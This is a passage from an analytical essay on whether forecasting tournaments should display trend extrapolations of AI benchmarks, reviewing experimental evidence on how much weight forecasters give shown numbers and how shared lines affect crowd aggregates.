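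AI tournaments have had the same problem on a smaller scale, with LEAP's 2% baseline for work hours and AI Digest's outdated record for Cybench. The organisers of a panel with five or six questions per survey have much less to check than SAGE's organisers did, so they have less excuse for getting a series wrong.

### Social scientists with historical data

Forecasters given only historical data may not use them well. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments on American society during the pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast each of the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams received 45 months of data and forecast the remaining six months.

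The organisers compared the teams of scientists with three simple methods: repeating the historical average, assuming small random changes from the latest value, and extending a straight line. On average, the scientists did no better. They clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They also did about as well as 802 members of the public who had seen the same data.

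A straight-line forecast would have helped the scientists a great deal on political polarisation in the second tournament, where their errors were about twice as large as the line's. But no single method was best on every measure. At least one of the three methods did about as well as the scientists, or better, on 11 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second, but an organiser would have had to guess beforehand which one to display.

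About half the teams based their forecasts on theory or intuition instead of the data. They were less accurate than the teams that used the data, and in the first tournament they were no more accurate than the public. Among the teams that used statistics, those with simpler methods did better. This is some reason to show forecasters a trend extrapolation rather than hope they will make one themselves. The evidence is only correlational, however, because teams that chose to use the data may have been more careful in other ways. Every team received the data, so the tournaments can't show what difference providing it made.

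The tournaments show how recent data can mislead after a sudden change. Many forecasts started close to the last few values before the pandemic, and several measures then moved sharply. Errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six, when some measures were returning to normal. Scientists who entered both tournaments forecast those later months better once they had seen data from the pandemic. Teams that joined only in November did just as well, so the newer data seem to have mattered more than revising an earlier forecast.

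### What carries over to AI questions

SAGE's questions covered much shorter periods than long-range AI questions do, staying open for an average of 87 days. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about a third in that time, but about 35-fold in three years. Errors in handling growth therefore matter much more in forecasts several years ahead. Showing a trend extrapolation by default on a long-range AI question could do much more good than SAGE's displays did, but also much more harm if it assumed the wrong growth rate.

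The series in these trials also differed from those in AI questions. Oil prices and monthly death counts go up and down, and few of the series grew exponentially for long. One of the models SAGE displayed was a random walk, whose central forecast is usually the latest value. Such a forecast gives people who already expect little change no reason to revise their own. An AI trend line would often predict much more change than they expect, and neither trial tested whether forecasters accept that kind of advice, or whether they should.

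How much the display could help also depended on how accurate the model was. In 2018 the model was less accurate than the volunteers and about as accurate as the paid workers, and in 2019 it was about as accurate as people overall. Moving towards a forecast that is no better than one's own helps only if the two tend to be wrong in different ways. A display can help more where the extrapolation is much more accurate than the crowd, as it was on ForecastBench but not on RE-Bench.

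AI benchmarks usually offer less data than the series in these trials. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, people tend to beat quantitative forecasts when data are sparse. Four or five record scores are almost no data for fitting an ARIMA model, so somebody has to choose the curve. The trials provide little evidence about displays that depend on that choice.

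We also can't learn much about AI specialists from paid online workers. Specialists may already know the published trends and may be better at spotting a trend line that is wrong. SAGE's participants seem to have been reluctant to rely on the models at all, and it isn't obvious that AI experts would share that reluctance. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) tried to measure it in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*.

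Later experiments gave forecasters a chatbot instead of a chart. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested one assistant designed to give good forecasting advice and another designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. It found that such assistants improve human accuracy. According to a survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), accuracy improved even with the overconfident assistant, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. If deliberately poor advice helps, some of the benefit may come from thinking longer about the question or from facts that turn up in the conversation. Forecasters shown a trend line would get neither benefit unless they stopped to question it.

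## How much weight do forecasters give to a number they are shown?

A default trend line could fail in two opposite ways. Forecasters might copy it, so that the tournament collects the same forecast hundreds of times, or they might ignore it, so that the display achieves nothing. The model weight, w, puts both on one scale:

final forecast = (1 − w) × own view + w × displayed forecast

The weight w is 0 for a forecaster who ignores the number shown and 1 for one who copies it. Experiments have produced estimates of w from about 0.14 to 0.65. The lowest estimate comes from the setting most like a forecasting tournament, but none of the experiments showed participants a trend in AI capabilities.

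### Anchoring, discounting and algorithm aversion

The fear of copying goes back to an anchoring experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. A 55-point difference in a meaningless number moved the median estimate by 20 points, which corresponds to a w of about 0.36.

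A trend line does carry some information, though. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of someone who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for, which is a sensible way to begin. Staying near a displayed number is a mistake only if forecasters give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

The opposite concern is that people give advice too little weight. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported experiments in which people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and could then revise their own. They gave their own estimates more weight than the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from such experiments, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the description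 of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Anchoring and discounting may both happen because people start from one number and don't move far enough away from it. They started from the number on display in the wheel study and from their own answer in the historical dates study.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use a formula's forecasts even when they are better than a person's. They asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

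Some people discount statistical forecasts before seeing them make any errors. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) had two groups forecast share prices, then gave both the same advice. One group believed the advice came from a human expert, and the other believed it came from a statistical method. The advice improved accuracy in both groups, but the group that believed it was statistical discounted it much more.

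In a second study, participants received advice from two sources. Two statistical sources influenced them as much as two human sources did, but when they received one of each, they paid much more attention to the human. A tournament that displays a trend line beside a named expert's forecast might therefore reduce the line's influence.

Aversion may matter less for a displayed line than these results suggest, because forecasters can blend the line with their own view instead of choosing between them. Harvey and De Baets (2025) report in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that learning the outcomes turned people against algorithms in studies that made them choose. Studies in which people forecast from past data and received the algorithm's forecast as advice had found the opposite. When Harvey and De Baets made people choose in this second kind of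 task, the difference disappeared.

### An estimate from a real tournament

Abeliuk and colleagues estimated w for unpaid volunteers on the SAGE platform. Everyone saw a chart of past data, and a randomly chosen group also saw a model's forecast, drawn as a green line with a shaded 95% band. SAGE's designers hoped people would anchor on the forecast.

Abeliuk and colleagues couldn't observe w directly, because the volunteers saw the line before they answered and nobody knew what each of them would otherwise have forecast. They used the unexposed group's forecasts as a stand-in. They assumed that the two groups would have had the same spread of opinions without the model, and that seeing it moved everyone in the exposed group the same fraction, w, of the way towards it. If the unexposed group's forecasts have mean μ and variance σ², and the model's forecast is m, then the exposed group's should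 have mean (1 − w)μ + wm and variance (1 − w)²σ². For each question and period, they chose the w that best fitted the actual forecasts.

The average w was 0.14. Most estimates were close to 0, so on many questions people hardly used the model at all.

The variance of forecasts fell from 0.073 without the model to 0.052 with it. (The paper's labels swap these two figures, but its text describes a fall.) If everyone had moved 14% of the way to the model's number (w = 0.14), the variance would have fallen to 0.054, close to the observed figure. If 14% of people had copied the model and everyone else had ignored it, the variance would have been at least 0.063. This suggests that many people moved a little, rather than a few moving all the way.

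One group is an imperfect stand-in for the other because, in the 2018 trial, the groups differed in accuracy even on questions with nothing to display. Some of the model's apparent influence could therefore be a difference between the people. Abeliuk and colleagues partly addressed this by estimating separate starting opinions for the more and less accurate halves of the forecasters, whom they identified from 126 other questions.

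Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight. On an otherwise average question where the model contradicted the group's view, w was about 0.15 for the skilled half and 0.07 for the rest. Skilled forecasters were also better at judging when to use the model. When its accuracy relative to people was one standard deviation higher than usual, their w rose by about 0.05, while the others' rose by less than 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero.

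People gave more weight to the model's forecast when it agreed with them. Abeliuk and colleagues counted a forecast as agreeing if it favoured the same outcome as the group at least as strongly. Agreement raised w from 0.07 to about 0.15 for less skilled forecasters and from about 0.15 to 0.20 for skilled ones. This is discouraging for AI questions. If a panel gives a milestone a 20% chance, a trend line implying 60% would probably get less weight than one implying 10%, because it contradicts the panel.

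People gave the model's forecast more weight the further it was from the group's. Earlier research that Abeliuk and colleagues cite found the opposite, that influence falls with distance. The difference could partly be a problem of measurement, because when two forecasts nearly coincide it is hard to tell whether anyone has moved from one to the other. Together, all the factors Abeliuk and colleagues examined explain only about a sixth of the variation in w.

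Even if the average weight was low, the display may still have done harm on some questions. One question asked for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018. Forecasters who had seen the model and those who hadn't made similar forecasts at first. Later, those who hadn't seen it moved towards the correct answer, while those who had seen it stayed closer to the model.

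### From 14% to 19%

LEAP's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026. If the survey page had shown a trend line reaching 50%, and the expert had given it the average w from SAGE, 0.14, the forecast would have risen only to 0.86 × 14 + 0.14 × 50, or about 19%. The actual score was at least 33%. A forecast of 33% would have required a w of 0.53.

Whether 0.14 is too low depends on how accurate the line is compared with the forecaster. Suppose both are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations h for the forecaster and m for the line. The expected squared error of the blend is (1 − w)²h² + w²m², which is smallest when w = h² / (h² + m²). If the two are equally accurate, the best w is 0.5. A w of 0.14 is best only if the line's typical error is about 2.5 times the forecaster's.

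But the same events often surprise both people and models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 0.14 on a trend line is right when the line's errors are only 1.5 times as large as the forecaster's. SAGE's volunteers may therefore have weighted the models fairly sensibly. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated people trusting the models more, and found that the gains from good models were offset by the losses from bad ones. They warn against applying their estimate where the models are much better or worse than those they studied.

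### Higher weights when people answer first

Students moved much further in a more recent experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026). The 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts, for instance, how many people will apply for a municipal grant. They made a first forecast, saw a number and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the numbers in advance but attributed them to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

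When they pooled all the answers, w was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human. When they calculated w for each person and averaged the results, it was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. The pooled figures are higher, and pooling gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast, so the students seem to have moved proportionally further in those cases, as SAGE's volunteers did. The city's AI ranks highest by one method and lowest by the other, and the uncertainty is large, so the experiment doesn't show a preference for either people or AI.

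Here is what each estimate would do to a forecast of 14% beside a line at 50%:

| Evidence | w | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Abeliuk and colleagues, tournament volunteers | 0.14 | 19% |
| *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, low-quality adviser | 0.32 | 26% |
| The same, neutral description | 0.37 | 27% |
| The same, high-quality adviser | 0.48 | 31% |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, city's AI, averaged by person | 0.38 | 28% |
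| The same, pooled | 0.65 | 37% |

These experiments don't establish that answering first raises w from 0.14 to 0.4 or more, because none of them randomly varied whether people saw the number before or after answering. They also differed in the advice given and in what participants could know. The students knew little about the invented city, whereas SAGE's volunteers could look up news about real events and return to a question for weeks.

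In some rounds, the students saw both AI recommendations at once. They gave a weight of 0.35 to their first forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. If forecasters treated two trend lines the same way, most of the second line's weight would come from the first line.

In other rounds, students had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's number. They got the number in about half the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of the rounds with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 students never got it. Similarly, most forecasters in the geopolitical competition never used the optional tools. Because the codes always got harder as the game went on, boredom may explain part of the students' decline.

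An organiser who knows w, the weight forecasters give the line, could in principle exaggerate the line to compensate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theory, an adviser who wants to move someone from x to r, with no competing advice, should recommend x + (r − x)/w. To move a forecaster from 14% to 33%, the display would have to show 65% if w were 0.37, and about 150%, an impossible score, if w were 0.14. Exaggerating the line would also be dishonest, and it would fail as soon as forecasters noticed and stopped trusting the line.

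### Changing good forecasts and ignoring useful ones

Research on sales forecasting looks at whether people use statistical forecasts at the right times. Sales often follow a regular pattern until a promotion interrupts it. A simple model can extend the pattern, but a person has to allow for the promotion. *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) reports an experiment in which people changed the statistical forecasts when the forecasts were highly reliable, and ignored them when they would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment. Seeing the forecasts still made people more accurate under some conditions.

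A displayed forecast can also improve accuracy without correcting the error that organisers care about. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, found that people's forecasts were too low during promotions and too high at other times. Showing them crude statistical forecasts reduced random error but left these biases in place. Forecasts that fully allowed for promotions almost eliminated the biases and reduced random error by 20%. If a panel's forecasts on AI questions are consistently too low, showing a trend line that is also too low might reduce random error without raising the forecasts much.

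People don't always forecast more accurately when they are shown a better model's forecast. In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) gave 123 people either a simple statistical forecast of retail sales or an advanced one that accounted for promotions. The advanced forecast did not consistently improve their accuracy.

In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), forecasters received a baseline forecast, the average effect of past promotions and other material about the upcoming promotion. The other material distracted them from the average. AI panels often put several paragraphs of background beside a question, which could distract forecasters from a trend line in the same way.

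People also tend to flatten long-term trends when they extend them by eye. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, lists this among the known biases. If growth continues, a forecaster who flattens the trend and then gives little weight to an extrapolation that doesn't will forecast too low for both reasons.

### Advice from a chatbot

Schoenegger and colleagues tested a more persuasive display, an AI assistant that forecasters could consult. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about quantities such as a share index, migrant arrivals and the number of AI papers that researchers would post online in December. Some used an assistant designed to give good advice, and others used one designed to be overconfident and give poor advice. Both were built on GPT-4 Turbo. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.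 Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the poor one, and the difference between the two could easily be chance.

When the researchers asked the poor assistant directly, its forecast was 471% too high for migrant arrivals and 322% too high for AI papers. The good assistant's forecast was 20% too high for migrant arrivals and 55% too low for AI papers. People using the poor assistant still had smaller errors on AI papers than the control group.

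One question distorted the overall result. It asked for Bitcoin's network hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and some participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast was about five orders of magnitude higher in the group with the poor assistant than in the group with the good one, and much closer to the truth. The assistants' own forecasts were both roughly right, with the good one's 49% too low and the poor one's 57% too high. Most people with the good assistant evidently didn't copy its forecast, perhaps because they never asked for one or because the poor assistant, which was overconfident, presented its number more forcefully. Schoenegger and colleagues aren't sure what happened.

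Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Even the smaller reduction is hard to explain by people copying the poor assistant's numbers. But we can't estimate w from this experiment, because participants made no forecasts before talking to the assistant. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so the poor assistant's advice may have helped only in comparison with a much weaker chatbot.

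Forecasters benefited equally regardless of skill, unlike on SAGE. But the researchers measured skill with only three short questions, which can't reliably identify good forecasters.

### What raises or lowers the weight

The best-supported way to raise w is to show that the source has been accurate. In the meta-analysis of advice, signs of the adviser's quality were the only characteristic that independently predicted how far people moved. In *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models* (De Baets and Harvey, 2020), 161 people made a forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Better models influenced them more, and they followed good models more readily as they gained experience. Harvey and De Baets later found that telling people how accurate algorithms and human judges had been could eliminate the effect of seeing outcomes. The effect of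 past accuracy was small on SAGE, where a model whose record was one standard deviation better got only about 0.02 more weight.

For most AI benchmarks, organisers have no such record to show, because a line fitted to four scores has no past forecasts to check. Organisers could instead report how the same fitting rule has done on other benchmarks, including its failures.

An explanation probably also helps. According to the textbook chapter *Human judgment*, people trust a statistical model less, and are more likely to discount it, when they find it hard to understand. Simple extrapolations have an advantage here, because a straight line or a stated doubling time is easier to understand than most models.

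Asking forecasters for an explanation can work too. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) compared three ways of getting people to use a statistical forecast. One made it the default answer, which people had to ask to change, and another required them to record a reason for changing it. Both improved accuracy and people's use of the forecast. The third, asking people to adjust the forecast instead of making a new one, was less successful. A pre-filled answer is a stronger intervention than a trend line beside an empty answer box, and it would let a hurried panelist submit the organisers' forecast without thinking. Requiring a reason seems easier to defend, and LEAP already awards prizes for written reasoning.

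Unfamiliarity with the subject has mixed effects on how much weight people give a number. Earlier research that Abeliuk and colleagues cite found that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. On SAGE, people gave the model slightly more weight where forecasters disagreed among themselves, but slightly less on questions where forecasts turned out to be inaccurate. Someone who doesn't know what a hash rate is can't tell that a displayed number is wrong. A member of the public facing an obscure AI benchmark is in much the same position, unlike an engineer who has worked with it.

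Organisers can't settle the matter by asking forecasters whether they want a trend line, because Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that people's preference for one kind of advice didn't predict whether or how they used it. A higher w also doesn't always improve a forecast. Daschner and Obermaier point out in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that research on getting people to follow algorithms has largely ignored the risk that the advice is bad. If the trend line is at 50% but the score stays at 14%, a forecaster who would otherwise have predicted 14% misses by five points with a w of 0.14 and by 23 points with a w of 0.65.

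## What does one shared extrapolation do to the crowd's forecast?

The weight w describes how a displayed trend line changes one person's forecast, but tournaments publish an aggregate of many forecasts. Aggregates tend to be accurate because people's errors partly cancel. Jack Soll, who teaches at Duke University, asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the answers range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the correct answer is $69. An average that close takes some luck, since a single $2,000 guess in a class of 100 raises the average by about $19.

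Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose each forecast misses by a common bias, b, plus an individual error with standard deviation σ, and that any two people's individual errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts is then

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding forecasters reduces only the independent part of their errors. If individual forecasts are typically off by 20 points, with independent errors and no common bias, the mean of 100 forecasts is typically off by 2 points and the mean of 1,000 by 0.6. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the means are typically off by 11.1 and 11.0 points, so the extra 900 people barely improve the forecast. Adding a common bias of 20 points raises both figures to about 23.

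### What the line does to the average

Now show everyone a line with an error of m, and suppose that each person gives it the same weight, w. The crowd's bias becomes

(1 − w)b + wm

Individual errors shrink to (1 − w) times their former size, so the mean also becomes a little less noisy. The median moves the same way if every forecaster gives the extrapolation the same weight w.

Broad panels have mostly been too low on AI capabilities, so let b be −s, where s is the crowd's shortfall. The line reduces the size of the bias if (1 − w)(−s) + wm lies between −s and s. This gives two conditions. The line has to be less low than the crowd (m > −s), and it must not overshoot the outcome by more than s(2 − w)/w. Here is what that means for a crowd that is 20 points too low:

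| w | Crowd's error with a perfect line | Crowd's error with a line 60 points too high | Largest overshoot that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −17.2 | −8.8 | 266 points |
| 0.5 | −10 | +20 | 60 points |
| 1 | 0 | +60 | 20 points |

At 0.14, the weight estimated for SAGE's volunteers, a line has little effect on the crowd's forecast, whether good or bad. A perfect line would remove less than three points of the crowd's 20-point underestimate. A line would have to overshoot by about 266 points to make the forecast worse, which is impossible on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, so any line higher than the crowd's forecast would help. At higher weights, a line can help much more, but it has to be much more accurate to do so.

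The case reverses when the crowd is unbiased. Its bias goes from zero to wm, so any error in the line makes a large crowd less accurate. FrontierMath shows both situations. The result at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, well above LEAP's median forecast but almost exactly AI Digest's. This is what the straight line (34%) and the S-shaped curve (77%) through two early scores would have done to each:

| Crowd | No line | 34% line, w = 0.14 | 34% line, w = 0.5 | 77% line, w = 0.14 | 77% line, w = 0.5 |
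|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 31% | 31.4% | 32.5% | 37.4% | 54% |
| AI Digest | 40% | 39.2% | 37% | 45.2% | 58.5% |

Either line would have made AI Digest's forecast worse at either weight. LEAP's forecast would have improved most with the very inaccurate 77% line, if people gave it little weight. An organiser therefore can't tell from a line's accuracy alone whether showing it will help. They also need to know, before the question closes, which way the crowd will be wrong and by roughly how much.

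A shared extrapolation can improve a small panel's forecast even when the panel is unbiased, because the average of a few forecasts is still noisy. If ten forecasters make independent errors of typically 20 points, giving half the weight to the extrapolation improves their average as long as the extrapolation is off by less than about 11 points. With 1,000 forecasters, it has to be off by less than about one point to help.

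In practice people give the line different weights, so its effect on the mean depends on who moves. Suppose half a panel says 20%, the other half says 40%, the line is at 60% and the average w is 0.14. If everyone gives the line the same weight, the mean rises from 30% to 34.2%. If only the people at 40% move, it rises to 32.8%, and if only the people at 20% move, it rises to 35.6%. If AI forecasters give a line more weight when it agrees with their own forecasts, as SAGE's volunteers did, it will mostly move people who were fairly close to it, and the mean will rise by less than the average weight suggests.

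### Experiments with shared numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known evidence that a shared number can damage a crowd's estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six numerical questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, every member's estimate on another two, and nothing on the other two.

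Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer had been near the middle of the estimates but ended up closer to the edge, and the students became more confident. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

The results don't require so strong a conclusion. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are 20, 40 and 60 and the truth is 50. The individuals' average squared error is about 367 and the variance is about 267, so the squared error of the mean is 100. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the average squared error falls to about 167 and the variance to about 67, so the squared error of the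 mean is still 100. A loss of diversity makes the mean less accurate only if the individuals' average squared error falls by less than the variance does.

In one case from the Zurich experiment, showing groups an inaccurate number helped. Most students guessed the number of murders too low, but a few guessed far too high. The median of the first estimates was 170 and the arithmetic mean was 838, while the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues report that the collective error fell slightly because showing groups their arithmetic mean pulled the low estimates up towards the truth. The overshoot formula predicts this for a crowd that starts too low and gives limited weight to the number it is shown.

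The false impression of agreement is a more serious problem for tournaments. Suppose the middle half of a panel's forecasts runs from 30% to 50%, and the organisers show a line at 80%. With a w of 0.5, that range becomes 55% to 65%. The new range looks more certain because it is narrower, but it excludes a result of 45%, which was well inside the original range. People who use forecasts often read a narrow spread as a sign that the experts know the answer. On SAGE, the variance of forecasts fell by more than a quarter even though the average weight was low.

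*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment, which Becker first published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone, and the rest were in groups of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own answer twice.

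In groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%. The people who started closest to the truth revised their answers least, so they had more influence on the final average. People working alone could also revise their answers, but their group averages did not improve.

The other groups had one randomly chosen member whose estimate many more people could see. When that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43%. When it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. This member could pull the group towards the truth even with a worse estimate than the group's, as long as the two estimates were on opposite sides of the truth. Across all the questions, these groups showed no reliable gain or loss in accuracy.

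A default trend line is much more like that central member than like one of a group of equals, because everyone sees it and it doesn't change when the group's views do. Similarly, Abeliuk and colleagues expected SAGE's models to shift the average forecast as well as narrow the spread, because a model's forecast doesn't depend on what participants think. The comparison with a central member is a little unfair to trend lines, since a well-tested extrapolation should be better than a randomly chosen person's guess.

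The benefit that Becker found among equals may not carry over to trend lines either. It depended on accurate people revising their estimates less than others did, whereas on SAGE the skilled forecasters gave the model more weight than the others did. The benefit also did not appear in his later experiment on financial forecasts, where individuals became more accurate but the accuracy of the group's average stayed about the same.

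Other replies to the Zurich experiment reject the question of whether social influence is good or bad for crowds overall. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simple mathematical model of people influencing one another and concludes that the question makes no sense, because the effect depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd is to begin with. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how centralised the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. Both conclusions fit the formula for a displayed line, in which the crowd's starting error matters as much as the line's error.

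### Knowledge that people stop reporting

The formula treats each person's view as an error to average away. But some forecasters know things others don't, such as how a new model did on an unpublished test. If they move towards the extrapolation, the aggregate reflects less of what they know.

This seems to have happened on Estimize, a website where investors, students and finance professionals forecast company earnings. In 2015, Da and Huang worked with the site to hide the crowd's forecasts from randomly chosen users (*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2019). They paired each "blind" forecast from these users with one that another user made at about the same time with the crowd's forecasts visible.

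Users who could see the crowd's forecasts were individually more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 earnings reports. A fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 flips about 2% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that blind forecasts produce a better average, though it is weaker than Da and Huang's reported probability of less than one in 10,000 would suggest.

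Blind users could then see the crowd's forecasts and revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the original forecasts significantly beat the average of the revised ones ten times and lost twice, but the differences were tiny. The ten wins add up to about 3.2 cents. The two losses add up to about the same, almost all of it from Gilead, so hiding the crowd's forecasts improved the average more often but not by more in total.

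Estimize found the results convincing, and since November 2015 it has hidden other users' forecasts at first. Over the next year its consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. Other changes over those years could explain part of the gain.

The experiment is weaker evidence against default displays than it first appears. Even the blind users saw a chart of past earnings and the current Wall Street consensus, which Da and Huang say prevented completely uninformed forecasts. Estimize hid the crowd's own number from them but showed everyone an outside forecast by default, and nobody tested what would have happened without the outside forecast.

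In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll analyse why an average forecast relies too much on shared information even when every forecaster uses it sensibly. In one of their examples, all the forecasters see the same signal, and each also has a private one. If the shared signal is four times as informative as any one person's private signal, each person should give it 80% of the weight, and the average of 100 people's forecasts then gives it 80% too. But the 100 private signals together are 25 times as informative as the shared one, so the best combined forecast would give the shared signal only about 4%.

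One remedy, called pivoting, is to ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. Suppose the extrapolation shown to everyone is 60%, people's private information points on average to 40%, and each person weights the two equally. Their forecasts average 50%. When they guess what others will say, they know that everyone has seen the extrapolation, and their best estimate of other people's private information is their own forecast. So their guesses average 55%, halfway between 60% and 50%. The gap between the guesses and the actual average of 50% shows that private information points lower than the extrapolation. Pivoting uses such gaps to separate private information from shared information and recombine them with better weights. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, two of them on real-world forecasts,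 and finds that a simple version of pivoting can significantly outperform the crowd's average.

With a displayed trend line, the organisers already know the shared number, which should make it easier to separate from forecasters' private information. But the example assumes that errors in private information cancel. If most of a panel forecasts too low for the same reason, such as reading percentages linearly, removing the line's influence would bring back the original error. Pivoting suits a crowd with extensive and varied knowledge, which AI panels have not always had.

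### One error on many questions, or counted twice

Organisers would probably use the same fitting rule for every question, so the lines could all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions, the lines are typically off by 30 points, and w is 0.5. If the lines' errors are independent, they typically shift the average error across the tournament by about 3.4 points, up or down. If one cause, such as a general slowdown in AI progress, makes every line 30 points too high, they raise it by 15 points.

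This doesn't change the expected score on any single question, but the tournament as a whole tends to do either very well or very badly in a given year. Anyone who reads the 20 forecasts together to judge how fast AI is progressing may also mistake them for 20 separate pieces of evidence, when much of the agreement comes from one assumption about growth.

A line can also enter the same aggregate twice, as SAGE's models did. If an organiser gives a displayed line a share v of the aggregate, its total weight is

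v + (1 − v)w

If an organiser sets v to 0.5 to split the weight equally between the crowd and the line, the line's total weight will be 0.57 if w is 0.14, and 0.75 if w is 0.5. To give the line half the weight, the organiser would need to set v to 0.42 in the first case and zero in the second. If w is above 0.5, the line already has more than half the weight before the organiser adds any. Choosing v therefore requires an estimate of w, which in turn requires a group of forecasters who haven't seen the line.

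Double counting can start even earlier, with forecasters who have already used the published trend. If they treat the extrapolation the tournament shows them as independent support for their view, they will give the same data too much weight.

### Why some platforms hide the crowd's forecast at first

Metaculus shows forecasters the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. As of October 2025, it hides this number from everyone for a while after a question opens. Metaculus says this avoids giving "inordinate weight to the very first predictions", which might bias later ones. Users can also hide the number in their settings.

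Suppose 100 people forecast one after another, and each gives 50% weight to the average of all the forecasts so far and the rest to their own judgment. The first person then determines about 11% of the final average, instead of the 1% they would if everyone forecast independently. If each person gives the earlier average 14% weight, the first person's share is about 2%. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, later forecasters ignore what they know, and the crowd's forecast is no more accurate than the first person's.

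Hiding the crowd's forecast for a time lets enough independent forecasts accumulate that no single one matters much. This argument doesn't directly apply to a trend line, which doesn't depend on who answers first. But in the same example, a trend line with a w of 0.5 would determine half of the final average, over four times the first forecaster's share. The trend line's share would stay the same however many people joined.

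Metaculus also excludes bots from its aggregates by default. This limits another source of double counting, since bots may extend the same published trends that people have already used. Metaculus explains that crowds work on the condition that "the whole group is not biased in the same way".

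## Which display rule suits which tournament and which question?

Metaculus withholds the crowd's forecast for a while and then shows it. An organiser with a trend extrapolation could make the same compromise, or one of several others:

| Rule | Benefit | Risk | Work for organisers | If the line or data are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | Answers owe nothing to the organisers' forecast | Hurried people miss a well-known trend | Almost none | No shared error from the platform |
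| Chart of past values | Saves people looking up the data | Dates and axes still suggest a trend | Checking one series | People extend the wrong data themselves |
| One line by default | Reaches everyone | Shared errors and a false look of agreement | Checking the series and choosing a curve | The error enters every answer that used the line |
| Several lines with bands and track records | Shows how much depends on the curve | Takes longer to read, and people can pick the line they like | The most, since each line needs a history | The other lines may offset it |
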